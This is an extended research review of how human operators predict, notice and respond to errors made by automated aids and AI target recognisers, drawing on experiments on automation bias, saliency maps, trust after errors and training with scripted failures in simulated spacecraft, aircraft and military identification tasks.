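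Even so, agreement in the original experiments was above chance. Reviewers of *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* asked whether this was compatible with Zhou and Firestone's more modest conclusion, that intuition is a better guide to machine errors than most people had supposed. It seems to be, at least for those images. The reply does rule out the stronger interpretation, that people can predict how a machine will classify almost any image.

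The one hint that practice helps came from the coloured static, where participants did better on later trials than on earlier ones. But the same eight images stayed on screen throughout while the labels changed, so participants may have improved partly by ruling out images they had already used.

### From choosing a failure to noticing one

These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Zhou and Firestone told participants that the machine had given a surprising answer, and the picture's true identity was not among the options, so participants never had to suspect an error. An operator sees a long run of mostly correct boxes and is not told when one is wrong.

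When errors are rare, even a fairly good sense of where they fall produces many false suspicions. Suppose a recogniser makes 1,000 detections and 50 are wrong, and suppose an operator doubts them at the rates that Yang and colleagues measured:

- The operator would doubt about 16 of the 50 errors.
- The operator would also doubt about 140 of the 950 correct detections.

Only about one doubt in ten would be justified, and people would miss 34 errors. The real rates would differ, since people who see few errors probably become less suspicious, but they would then also miss more errors.

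Success with photographs of birds and umbrellas is weak evidence that people could predict the errors of the radar networks that Shaya tested. A straw umbrella looks a bit like a broom, so a person who studies the photograph can see the reason for the mistake. Many errors of vehicle recognisers have no such visible reason. A network might call a truck a tank because the tanks in its training images stood on similar ground, even if the truck looks nothing like a tank. The operator would have to know about the training images to predict this error. With radar, the operator may also be unable to judge what an image resembles.

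### Do saliency maps or examples help?

If the reason for an error lies inside the network, showing people some of the network's workings might help them predict the error. Folke and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with 160 people in four equal groups. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network. Another saw four example photographs, two for each possible label, which a program had chosen to lead a learner towards the network's answer. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither.

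The paper reports its results as log-odds, which convert to percentages with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For natural adversarial images without help, x is −1.06, which gives 26%. Saliency maps add 1.01, so x becomes −0.05 and p becomes 49%. The same conversion gives the rest of the table:

| What people had to predict | No help | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
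| Errors on natural adversarial images | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Errors on ordinary photographs | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Correct answers on ordinary photographs | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

(Folke and colleagues write that maps helped about four times as much as examples on the adversarial images, but their own coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, suggest about twice as much.)

Both aids helped people catch errors, and maps only slightly worsened their predictions of correct answers. Folke and colleagues think maps worked better on the adversarial images because they show when a network is responding to something strange. But 49% is still no better than chance. The maps made people less sure that the network would agree with them, but people were still not good at predicting when it would disagree.

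Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they gave 66 people both maps and examples. These participants predicted 44% of the network's mistakes, up from 33%, and 79% of its correct answers, down from 85%. In the invented case of 1,000 detections, an operator with this help would doubt about 22 of the 50 errors instead of 16, and about 200 correct detections instead of 140. About one in ten doubts would be justified, with or without the help. Whether it is worth checking 60 more correct detections to find six more errors depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

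Other research on saliency maps gives mixed results. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that the maps helped people predict a classifier's output significantly better, but judged their usefulness to be limited. One difficulty is that people naturally divide a picture into meaningful parts, such as a wheel or a door, while the network may not base its decision on such parts. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and concluded that recent findings had severely dampened the early optimism about saliency maps.

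An operator's situation also differs from these tests because participants had to predict a label they could not see, while an operator's display already shows the label. An operator who sees a barn marked "flagpole" in a clear daylight picture doesn't need to predict the error. Prediction matters when the operator has no time to look at every box or can't judge the image by eye. It also matters for misses, but a saliency map that explains each box has nothing to explain where there is no box. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2025) leaves the prediction to a second network instead of a person.

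None of these experiments tested trained operators or used military imagery. Operators might do better than the participants, because they would spend far longer with one system and might learn which conditions cause it to make mistakes. But knowing vehicles well would not necessarily help. Yang and colleagues found that the gap between how well people predicted correct answers and how well they predicted mistakes was especially large for familiar categories, where people were surest of the answer themselves. An expert who recognises a T-72 at a glance may find it harder than a novice to imagine the software misidentifying it.

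## How do people respond to machine errors that make no sense to them?

An operator who didn't foresee an error may still catch it when it appears. If a recogniser puts a box labelled "tank" around a haystack, the operator may notice the label is wrong, trust the recogniser less, and use it differently afterwards, for example by searching the whole image instead of checking only the boxes.

These three responses often do not change together. In the experiment by Monfort and colleagues, the group harmed by false alarms reported about as much trust as the other group. For *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed ten students and five engineers with a background in machine learning. Many considered trusting a system the same as relying on it, but one participant would rely on a system without trusting it.

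### Are strange errors easier to notice?

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, tested this with text instead of images. They showed online participants 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a jacket or a laptop. Each sentence was labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and participants said whether the label was correct. For three groups of 45 people, the researchers mislabelled eight of the 30 sentences, so all three invented classifiers were 73% accurate.

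The groups differed only in which sentences the errors appeared on. One group saw them on easy sentences, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood. Another saw them on difficult sentences, which 70–80% of people had classified correctly in an earlier test. The third saw them on sentences that were impossible to classify, such as one about buying "a new cheap one".

| Sentences with the errors | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted | Accuracy that participants estimated |
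| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | about 0.1 of 8 | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult | about 3.8 of 8 | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible | about 4.7 of 8 | 86% | 78% |

(The paper gives the share of labels accepted in each set of ten sentences. The second column assumes that participants accepted the two correct labels in the set with the errors.)

People caught nearly every error on easy sentences but accepted about half of the errors on difficult ones. Some said they agreed with the label when in doubt. No reader could have known the right label for an impossible sentence, so accepting a wrong one was hardly a lapse.

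Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily and so weigh more heavily when people estimate how often a classifier is wrong. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people remembered how often they disagreed with the classifier and did not penalise it further for absurd mistakes. Those who saw errors on easy sentences rejected 36% of all labels, including some correct ones, and estimated that 34% were wrong.

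An operator would have to keep such a tally for much longer than 30 sentences. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines this problem by varying how noticeable an aid's errors are and how much experience people have with the aid.

### People missed near railway tracks

In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) studied how harshly people judge such errors. (This is not the Mueller who described cognitive anthropomorphism.) Each of three experiments had 33 participants, none recruited as experts. They watched 48 sequences of ten still images showing people near railway tracks. Red ellipses marked everyone the "AI" had detected, and participants rated its performance from 0 to 100.

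Müller placed every mark and every error by hand, without using a detector. A miss was plausible if the unmarked person was harder to see or recognise, for example because they were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and implausible if the person was in plain sight. Only the first experiment included implausible misses.

| Experiment | No errors | Plausible misses | Other errors tested |
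| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.0 | 66.2 | 53.9 (implausible misses) |
| 2 | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.8 (false alarms) |
| 3 | 95.8 | 71.5 | 65.1 (plausible misses and false alarms together) |

In the first experiment, plausible misses lowered the rating by about 29 points, and implausible misses lowered it by a further 12. People therefore rated strange errors more harshly, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all. Even when the missed person was barely visible, ratings were only about 70.

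Strangeness may explain only part of the 12 points. People who are hard to see are often far away, where a train still has time to brake, so the plausible misses also tended to be less dangerous. Danger had the largest effect of any factor Müller examined. Plausible misses scored 36.3 when the person was on the track close to the train and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the track, even though the instructions told participants that the AI could not judge danger.

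For people on the track close to the train, plausible misses scored lower than implausible ones (36.3 against 44.9). Müller did not test this difference, and the missed people were not the same in both cases. Still, the result suggests that an operator may be angrier when the system misses a half-hidden tank nearby than when it misses an obvious truck on the horizon.

Timing could also have contributed. People usually looked larger later in a sequence, so a plausible miss often meant that the AI detected someone late, while an implausible one meant that it lost someone it had already found. Many participants complained about such losses. Participants also rated whole sequences more harshly than the individual images in them. For implausible misses, the average rating was 69.0 for individual images but 53.9 for the sequence, so a few misses lowered participants' opinion of the rest of the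 sequence.

These experiments measured people's judgments, but participants never had to decide whether to use the system. Errors were also easy to notice, because participants saw the original image beside the marked one and had no other task. Müller cites work by Huegli and colleagues in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust, so the ratings in these experiments are a poor guide to what operators would do.

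### A cat labelled as an aeroplane

Heuer and Breiter interviewed people about real errors. Participants had first reviewed the output of three trained networks, which sorted tiny photographs into ten categories with 51%, 65% and 83% accuracy. Several thought better of a network when its wrong answers were plausible. They considered mistaking a cat for a dog less serious than mistaking it for an aeroplane. One engineer said that the first error "destroyed my trust".

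Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these reactions are, but their results are consistent with Müller's ratings. Heuer and Breiter suggest that developers could design the types of error a network makes, so that plausible errors increase trust and implausible ones signal that the system is inaccurate.

Making a target recogniser's errors more plausible could be dangerous. If operators respond as Papenmeier's participants did, they will overlook more of the plausible errors and trust the system more as a result. For example, an operator in a hurry is more likely to believe the system when it labels a truck as a tank than when it labels a haystack as one.

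### Do people stop using the aid?

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported the classic evidence in 2006, from two experiments in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. In the second, it made misses or false alarms, either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones.

When the aid made errors on easy trials, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they needed it most. This happened in the first experiment even though the aid that missed easy targets missed no difficult ones. People also began to report targets on weaker evidence, and they performed worse overall than people whose aid erred only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

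A recent experiment found that errors had much less effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The researchers made one, three or five of the attempts fail, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

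Participants bid less to use the tool as its errors increased, with averages of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on simple diagrams and $0.25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But errors on simple diagrams did cause a slightly larger fall in how useful participants expected AI to be.

The two studies may disagree because Anthis and colleagues made their pattern of errors easy to see. They showed the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then summarised the results. They suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern if they can see it clearly. An operator rarely would. Someone who sees a haystack labelled as a tank, and later a bus labelled as a truck, has no obvious way to know that similar ground caused both mistakes. Madhavan and colleagues' results may therefore be the better guide to target recognition,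 although they are now twenty years old.

Anthis and colleagues found one exception in the newer study. Among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, five errors on simple diagrams lowered bids significantly more than five errors on complex ones. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

The bids also suggest that people undervalued a good tool. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep succeeding nine times in ten would have bid about $0.45, but the average bid after one error was $0.27. Part of the gap may be reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions and might have expected to do worse than the demonstration. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless.

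An aid's failures also seem to affect people more than its successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave people an aid that identified faults in a system they were supervising. The aid's failures affected both trust and complacency (checking an aid less than its reliability warrants) more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

### When an explanation restores too much trust

If a strange error makes people distrust a useful aid, a trainer might explain why the aid makes such errors. Dzindolet and colleagues tested this approach in three studies in 2003. Students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain around Fort Sill, Oklahoma, showed a camouflaged soldier.

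The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

An explanation can make an error seem reasonable without helping anyone spot the next one. Telling an operator that "the network sometimes confuses haystacks with tanks because of their outline" could make an alarming mistake seem familiar. Telling the operator where errors occur would be more useful. An operator who knows that the network often mislabels objects in stubble fields, for example, could check its labels there. Madhavan and colleagues similarly recommended giving operators specific information about an aid's limitations.

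### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The studies so far measured civilians, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

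On the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. These are commission errors, in which an operator accepts wrong advice from an aid.

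General trust in AI does not explain the difference, since cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cadets were, however, less inclined to agree that AI is more accurate than people. They changed their answers less often than the public whatever the advice. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

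Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' results, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the groups differed in nationality and familiarity with AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, answering 77% correctly in practice compared with 52% for the public, barely above guessing. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this difference.

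The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This count probably includes people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change, in which case it overstates their distrust. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, about the number of easier trials in which they received any AI advice, right or wrong. If half of those trials had correct advice, the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe given how rarely they switched to wrong advice.

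None of the advice was absurd, since there were only two possible answers. Participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong. A recogniser's display usually shows the box from the start, so operators might follow wrong advice more often than these cadets did.

### When the operator can see the image, and when that is not enough

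Strange errors should be safer than plausible ones if the operator looks at the image and can interpret it. Papenmeier's results support this, since people accepted almost none of the obvious errors. But people who can see the image still sometimes follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

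The radiologists could see the image, but rating a mammogram takes judgment, and a wrong rating does not look absurd the way a cat labelled as an aeroplane does. Similarly, a truck labelled as a tank in a radar image may not look wrong to the operator.

Lack of time also removes much of the advantage. The chance of catching an error is the chance that the operator inspects the box multiplied by the chance that they then recognise the error. In an invented case, suppose an operator recognises 95% of strange errors and 50% of plausible ones on inspection:

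- If the operator inspects every box, they catch 95 of 100 strange errors and 50 of 100 plausible ones.
- If they inspect one box in five at random, they catch 19 strange errors and 10 plausible ones.

In the second case, 81 strange errors get through, no matter how obvious they would have been. A strange miss is even harder to catch because there is no box to inspect. Müller's participants noticed unmarked people in plain sight because they were comparing two pictures.

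An operator who does notice an absurd mistake then has to decide how much to change. Giving up the aid altogether can be costly if it finds targets that the operator would miss alone. But a sharp drop in trust may be right for a while, because a model's own errors tend to cluster. Recogniser B, from the earlier invented example, was wrong 5% of the time in familiar scenes and 55% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of its scenes were unfamiliar. After one error, the chance that the scene is of the unfamiliar kind rises from 20% to 22/30, or 73%. The chance that the next detection in the same kind of scene is wrong is then:

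0.73 × 0.55 + 0.27 × 0.05 ≈ 0.42

That is almost three times the average error rate of 15%. With recogniser A, whose errors do not depend on the scene, the chance would still be 15%. An operator using B would be right to check every box after seeing a haystack marked as a tank, at least until the unit moves. Staying just as suspicious after returning to familiar ground would be a mistake.

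## Does practice with one kind of failure prepare operators for another?

People who have seen an aid fail usually check it more closely afterwards. Scripted failures can produce that caution before operators rely on the aid for real decisions. But a trainer can only script failures that someone has thought of, so the value of the practice depends on transfer, the effect of training on performance in situations that differ from those practised. An operator who has practised with tanks that the software failed to mark may also question the label when the software marks a truck as a tank, or may have learned only to look for missed tanks.

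### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the most direct test, which did not involve weapons. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits automatically until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it. Students could check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each of these appeared only after a click and vanished after ten seconds. They also had to log a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared unpredictably, so checking took time from these other tasks.

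If the aid raises no alarm, a student who relies on it may overlook the fault. Psychologists call this an omission error. If the aid names the wrong fault and the student orders the wrong repair, that is a commission error.

Twenty-four students took part, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow the instructions. In a four-hour session, everyone learned to find and fix faults by hand. On another day, the researchers told all of them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it, and the students then practised with it for an hour. For half the students, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students had to record every fault, and an experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so they could not overlook the missed alarms. For the other half, the aid caught all ten faults. Every diagnosis during practice was correct.

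The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. If the aid missed a fault and a student did not respond before a reading passed its outer limit, the student had made an omission error.

| | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
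| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |

The percentages at the first missed alarm correspond to 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10, so the count seems to leave out two of the 23. If practice had made no difference, a split at least this strongly in its favour would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The warning alone clearly did little, since the eight students who overlooked the fault had also heard it.

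The practice did not carry over to the diagnoses. Before accepting a diagnosis, students looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it, and the two groups did not differ. When the aid finally named the wrong fault, 74% of the students accepted it, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups.

The comparison at the last fault is a weaker test of transfer than it looks, because the students who had only been warned had by then met two missed alarms during the test. Bahner and colleagues were therefore comparing students who had met four missed alarms with students who had met two. The first nine faults provide a better test, because at that stage only one group had seen the aid fail. The two groups checked its diagnoses equally thoroughly. Even this result is tentative, because with 11 or 12 students in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a fall in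 commission errors from, say, 85% to 60%.

The acceptance rate is worrying whatever caused it. All 23 participants had seen the aid overlook at least two faults, but about 17 still believed its wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the mistake had been more careful from the start, opening 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who later accepted the diagnosis. About a fifth of those who accepted it (three or four people) had looked at all the evidence against it.

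### Does distrust spread?

In an earlier companion experiment by two of the same researchers, the aid instead gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice. As Bahner and colleagues summarise it, these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that failures might occur. They did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. That last result came from an exploratory analysis, but together the experiments suggest that trainees learned to check only the function they had seen fail.

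By contrast, Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that distrust of one function spread to others in the same system. If so, practice with any failure would offer some protection against others, but it would also make operators suspicious of functions that work well.

Bahner and colleagues think operators should trust each function separately, because each deserves a different degree of reliance. Their students did this, and had no reason to think that an aid with a faulty alarm also had faulty diagnoses. With a learned recogniser there often is a reason, because the same network usually produces both the boxes and the labels, and unfamiliar ground can make both less accurate. An operator who finds a truck that the network missed at the edge of an unfamiliar town should therefore also become more doubtful of the labels nearby. Operators who keep their trust as separate as these students did will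 overlook that warning.

Students who overlooked a missed alarm were also no more likely than others to accept the wrong diagnosis. An instructor who tests trainees only with unmarked vehicles would therefore learn little about which of them believe wrong labels.

### Why the first failure does so much

The large difference between the groups at the first missed alarm had nearly disappeared by the second. The students who had only been warned apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had learned from two during practice.

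By the thirteenth fault of the test, the students who had practised with missed alarms had seen the aid miss 3 of 22 faults (14%), while the others had seen it miss 1 of 22 (5%). If vigilance depended on that count, the difference between the groups should have remained large. More likely, it depended on finding out first-hand that the aid could miss a fault, though the groups were too small to rule out some remaining difference.

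Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) focused on this first failure in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Their participants also diagnosed faults in a simulated process. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and then, without warning, gave either wrong advice or none. A control group had no aid. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had been hard to interpret because participants expected one error more than the other. In this study, neither the wrong-advice group nor the missing-advice group had seen the aid fail before.

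When the aid gave correct advice, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and found the work easier. Both kinds of failure reduced these benefits. People whose advice disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

This is probably because people put less effort into their own diagnosis after several flawless trials. When the advice disappears, they can see that they need to diagnose the problem themselves again. But wrong advice appears in the same place and looks like the correct advice before it, so nothing prompts them to do so.

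This does not show that a recogniser's misses are fairly harmless, because advice that disappears is more like a recogniser that has visibly stopped working than one that leaves a single truck unmarked among several marked ones. The missed alarms in the spacecraft experiment are a closer comparison. Nothing on the screen showed that the aid had failed, and 80% of the students without practice overlooked the first missed alarm.

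Trainers can at least make sure that the first failure happens in a simulator. Monfort and colleagues did this for experimental reasons when they gave everyone a very unreliable aid before the measured trials. But if people judge each of an aid's functions separately, each function may have its own first failure. In the spacecraft experiment, every student first saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis on the last fault, and most accepted it.

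### When trainees have already met a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how much one earlier failure of the same kind helps. Their 88 engineering students used a newer version of the spacecraft simulation, in which the aid also carried out the repair once the student had confirmed its diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues had reported the same experiment two years earlier, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

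The students had already spent about four hours learning to handle faults by hand and had passed a 45-minute test. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnosis before confirming it. For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many accepted that last diagnosis.

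| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One earlier failure cut students' commission errors by more than three-quarters. The numbers are small, though, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if the students without an earlier failure had made two fewer errors in total.

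The effect on checking lasted longer than the effect on trust. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure trusted the aid much less at first, and their trust recovered slowly. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over the two hours, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. So an operator who says they trust a system again may still be checking it carefully.

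Both failures in this experiment were wrong diagnoses. The result is good evidence that encountering one wrong diagnosis prepares people for another, but it doesn't show whether this also prepares them for a missed alarm.

The rate of commission errors also differs greatly between experiments with nearly the same task. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, Manzey and colleagues found a rate of about 20%, and they cite 21% from an earlier study. Bahner and colleagues found 74%, even after missed alarms. None of these percentages can be taken as an estimate for military operators.

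### Looking without seeing

Some students checked everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to the last diagnosis, then asked what they had looked at and what it had shown. Of the 11 who had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.
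- One had seen and remembered the contradiction, followed the aid anyway and could not clearly say why.

In another experiment in the same paper, 18 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every necessary reading. Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that contradicted the diagnosis. Those who saw contradictory readings but missed the error spent no longer on them than on any others. They seem to have kept checking out of routine after they stopped paying attention to the results.

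This makes training harder to assess. An instructor can easily record whether a trainee zoomed in on a box before accepting it, and software can record where the trainee looked. But both records would have looked perfect for most of those 18 students. Asking trainees what was inside the box, as Manzey and colleagues did with their readings, would be a better test.

### Can training prevent automation bias at all?

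In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own analysis, in beginners and experts and in individuals and teams. They concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and wrote that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

Manzey's later experiment is consistent with this, because one early failure made commission errors much rarer but did not prevent them. Two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The part about instructions also fits the spacecraft experiments, where every student had received a clear warning and many made the error anyway. The evidence suggests that practice with failures can reduce these errors, that warnings alone do much less, and that neither eliminates them.

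The same review found that operators become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. A trainee whose only task is judging boxes may therefore check every one and learn little about working under pressure. Trainees probably learn more from a scripted failure if it comes while they are also talking on the radio or steering a vehicle.

### Pilots and predictable emergencies

Airline pilots have practised scripted failures for decades, and regulations have required standardised tests, so the tests have been fairly predictable. Another problem, according to research on pilots, is that people may not recognise a failure they have practised if it looks different from how it did in training.

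In 2013, Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when emergencies were first presented just as they are in training. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

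The pilots knew the right response in both cases, so their difficulty was in recognising when it applied. Geven said that ordinary drills don't give practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take. Casner advised trainers to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise".

The fixed scripts for target recognisers described earlier share this weakness. If the software always misses the second vehicle in a column at minute twelve, trainees can learn to check the second vehicle. They may do very well in the exercise and still overlook an unmarked truck beside a barn, although the software's error is a miss in both cases.

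*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, a study of trainee pilots, cites Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed in New York State in 2009 after its crew misjudged an unexpected stall. The wings had stopped producing enough lift, and the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic safety system. The study also credits training with much of the fall in fatal accidents, from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years. Better aircraft must account for a good part of that fall, but scripted practice isn't useless just because it sometimes fails.

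### Does varied practice help?

Dutch researchers tested varied practice with 20 airline pilots, using a simulated light aircraft with two propellers that few of them knew well. Every pilot flew 14 short practice runs with a failed engine or a jammed rudder. For ten pilots the practice was predictable, because the researchers told them in advance what would fail and grouped similar runs together. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures, varied the side, the timing and the wind, and at first said only that something would go wrong. They explained each failure after the pilots had tried to deal with it. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes.

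In the main test, the right engine gradually lost power during take-off, the rudder later lost most of its effect, and the pilots then had to land. With one engine weaker than the other, an aircraft tends to turn and roll, and at low speed its control surfaces can no longer counteract this. The pilot therefore has to land faster than usual or use very little power. Nobody had practised such a landing, but the practice runs had demonstrated the principles behind it.

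Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. As the aircraft slowed to its minimum control speed on the approach, the predictable group was using 56% of full power on the good engine, compared with 19% in the varied group. Three pilots in the predictable group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made things worse.

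This is a large difference for half an hour of practice. However, the varied group showed no clear advantage with a failure unlike any it had practised. Before the main test, all the pilots had flown with an airspeed indicator that gradually began to read too low. Pilots who identified the problem took an average of 118 seconds in the varied group and 136 seconds in the predictable group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise similar and had not expected a difference. With only nine usable times in each group, they could have missed a modest one.

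The two tests suggest that varied practice helps people apply what they have learned to new combinations of familiar problems. They do not show that it makes people better at dealing with unexpected failures in general. A course that varied a recogniser's misses by vehicle, distance, cover and timing might prepare trainees for misses they had never seen, but it might not improve their response to wrong labels.

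During training, pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the failures, partly because nobody had told them what to expect. So an instructor who judged the course by exercise scores would probably choose the predictable version. The experiment does not establish how much variation is best. It also does not establish how long the advantage lasts, because the test came straight after the practice.

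Trainers also have to decide when to step in. Landman (2023) compared pilots who responded to a stall immediately during training with pilots who responded later. Letting pilots experience a developing stall improved their performance, even though they had to depart from the normal procedure to do so. The delayed group's advantage in recognising the signs of a stall fell just short of statistical significance. An instructor who applied this idea to target recognition would let the trainee act on a wrong label and see what followed before pointing out the error. That seems worth trying, though a stall gives increasingly obvious signs as it develops and a wrong label may give none.

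### From spacecraft to target recognition

The spacecraft aid's alarm corresponds roughly to a box on the operator's display, and its diagnosis to the label on the box. If the comparison holds, trainees who practise only with vehicles the recogniser has missed will learn to search the rest of the image but will not check labels any more than before. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. For a recogniser, that means at least missed vehicles, boxes around things that are not targets, and wrong labels. If the display shows confidence scores, trainees should also see wrong labels with high scores.

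In all of these experiments, however, researchers designed the failures. They varied which function failed, when it failed or how familiar the situation was, but never whether a trained network had produced the error. The results therefore do not show whether practice on scripted errors prepares operators for a model's own errors.

Checking was also unusually conclusive on the spacecraft. A student could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, which plainly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. An operator can similarly see from a daylight image that a haystack has been mislabelled as a tank, but usually can't see from a radar image that a truck has been. Training operators to check more often achieves little if the check can't reveal the error.

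Faults also arrived slowly, about once every six or seven minutes, whereas a recogniser can draw several boxes at once. They came singly, with correct advice in between, but a network used on unfamiliar ground may make several errors in a row. None of these experiments shows how people respond when the aid is wrong five times in a row.

Most of the participants were engineering students and the rest were airline pilots, and nobody tested them months later. Soldiers who use one system every day might become more careful or more complacent than the students.

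### The case for scripts as training in checking

Despite these limits, there is a good argument that scripted failures can prepare operators for errors no scriptwriter would invent. An operator who looks inside the box can see that a haystack is not a tank, whether a scriptwriter placed the label at random or a network produced it because of the surrounding stubble. On this view, scripted errors need not resemble the network's as long as they make the operator look inside the box.

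An operator also has few things to learn to check. Nearly every recogniser error, however strange its cause, appears to the operator as a miss, a false alarm or a wrong label. If a trainer scripts all three, operators will have seen each of the recogniser's functions fail before they work with a real network.

Manzey and colleagues' results are the best support for this argument. After encountering a single wrong diagnosis, students made fewer commission errors and kept checking carefully for two hours, even as their trust recovered. They seem to have learned to take checking seriously, since one example could hardly have taught them a rule about which diagnoses would be wrong.

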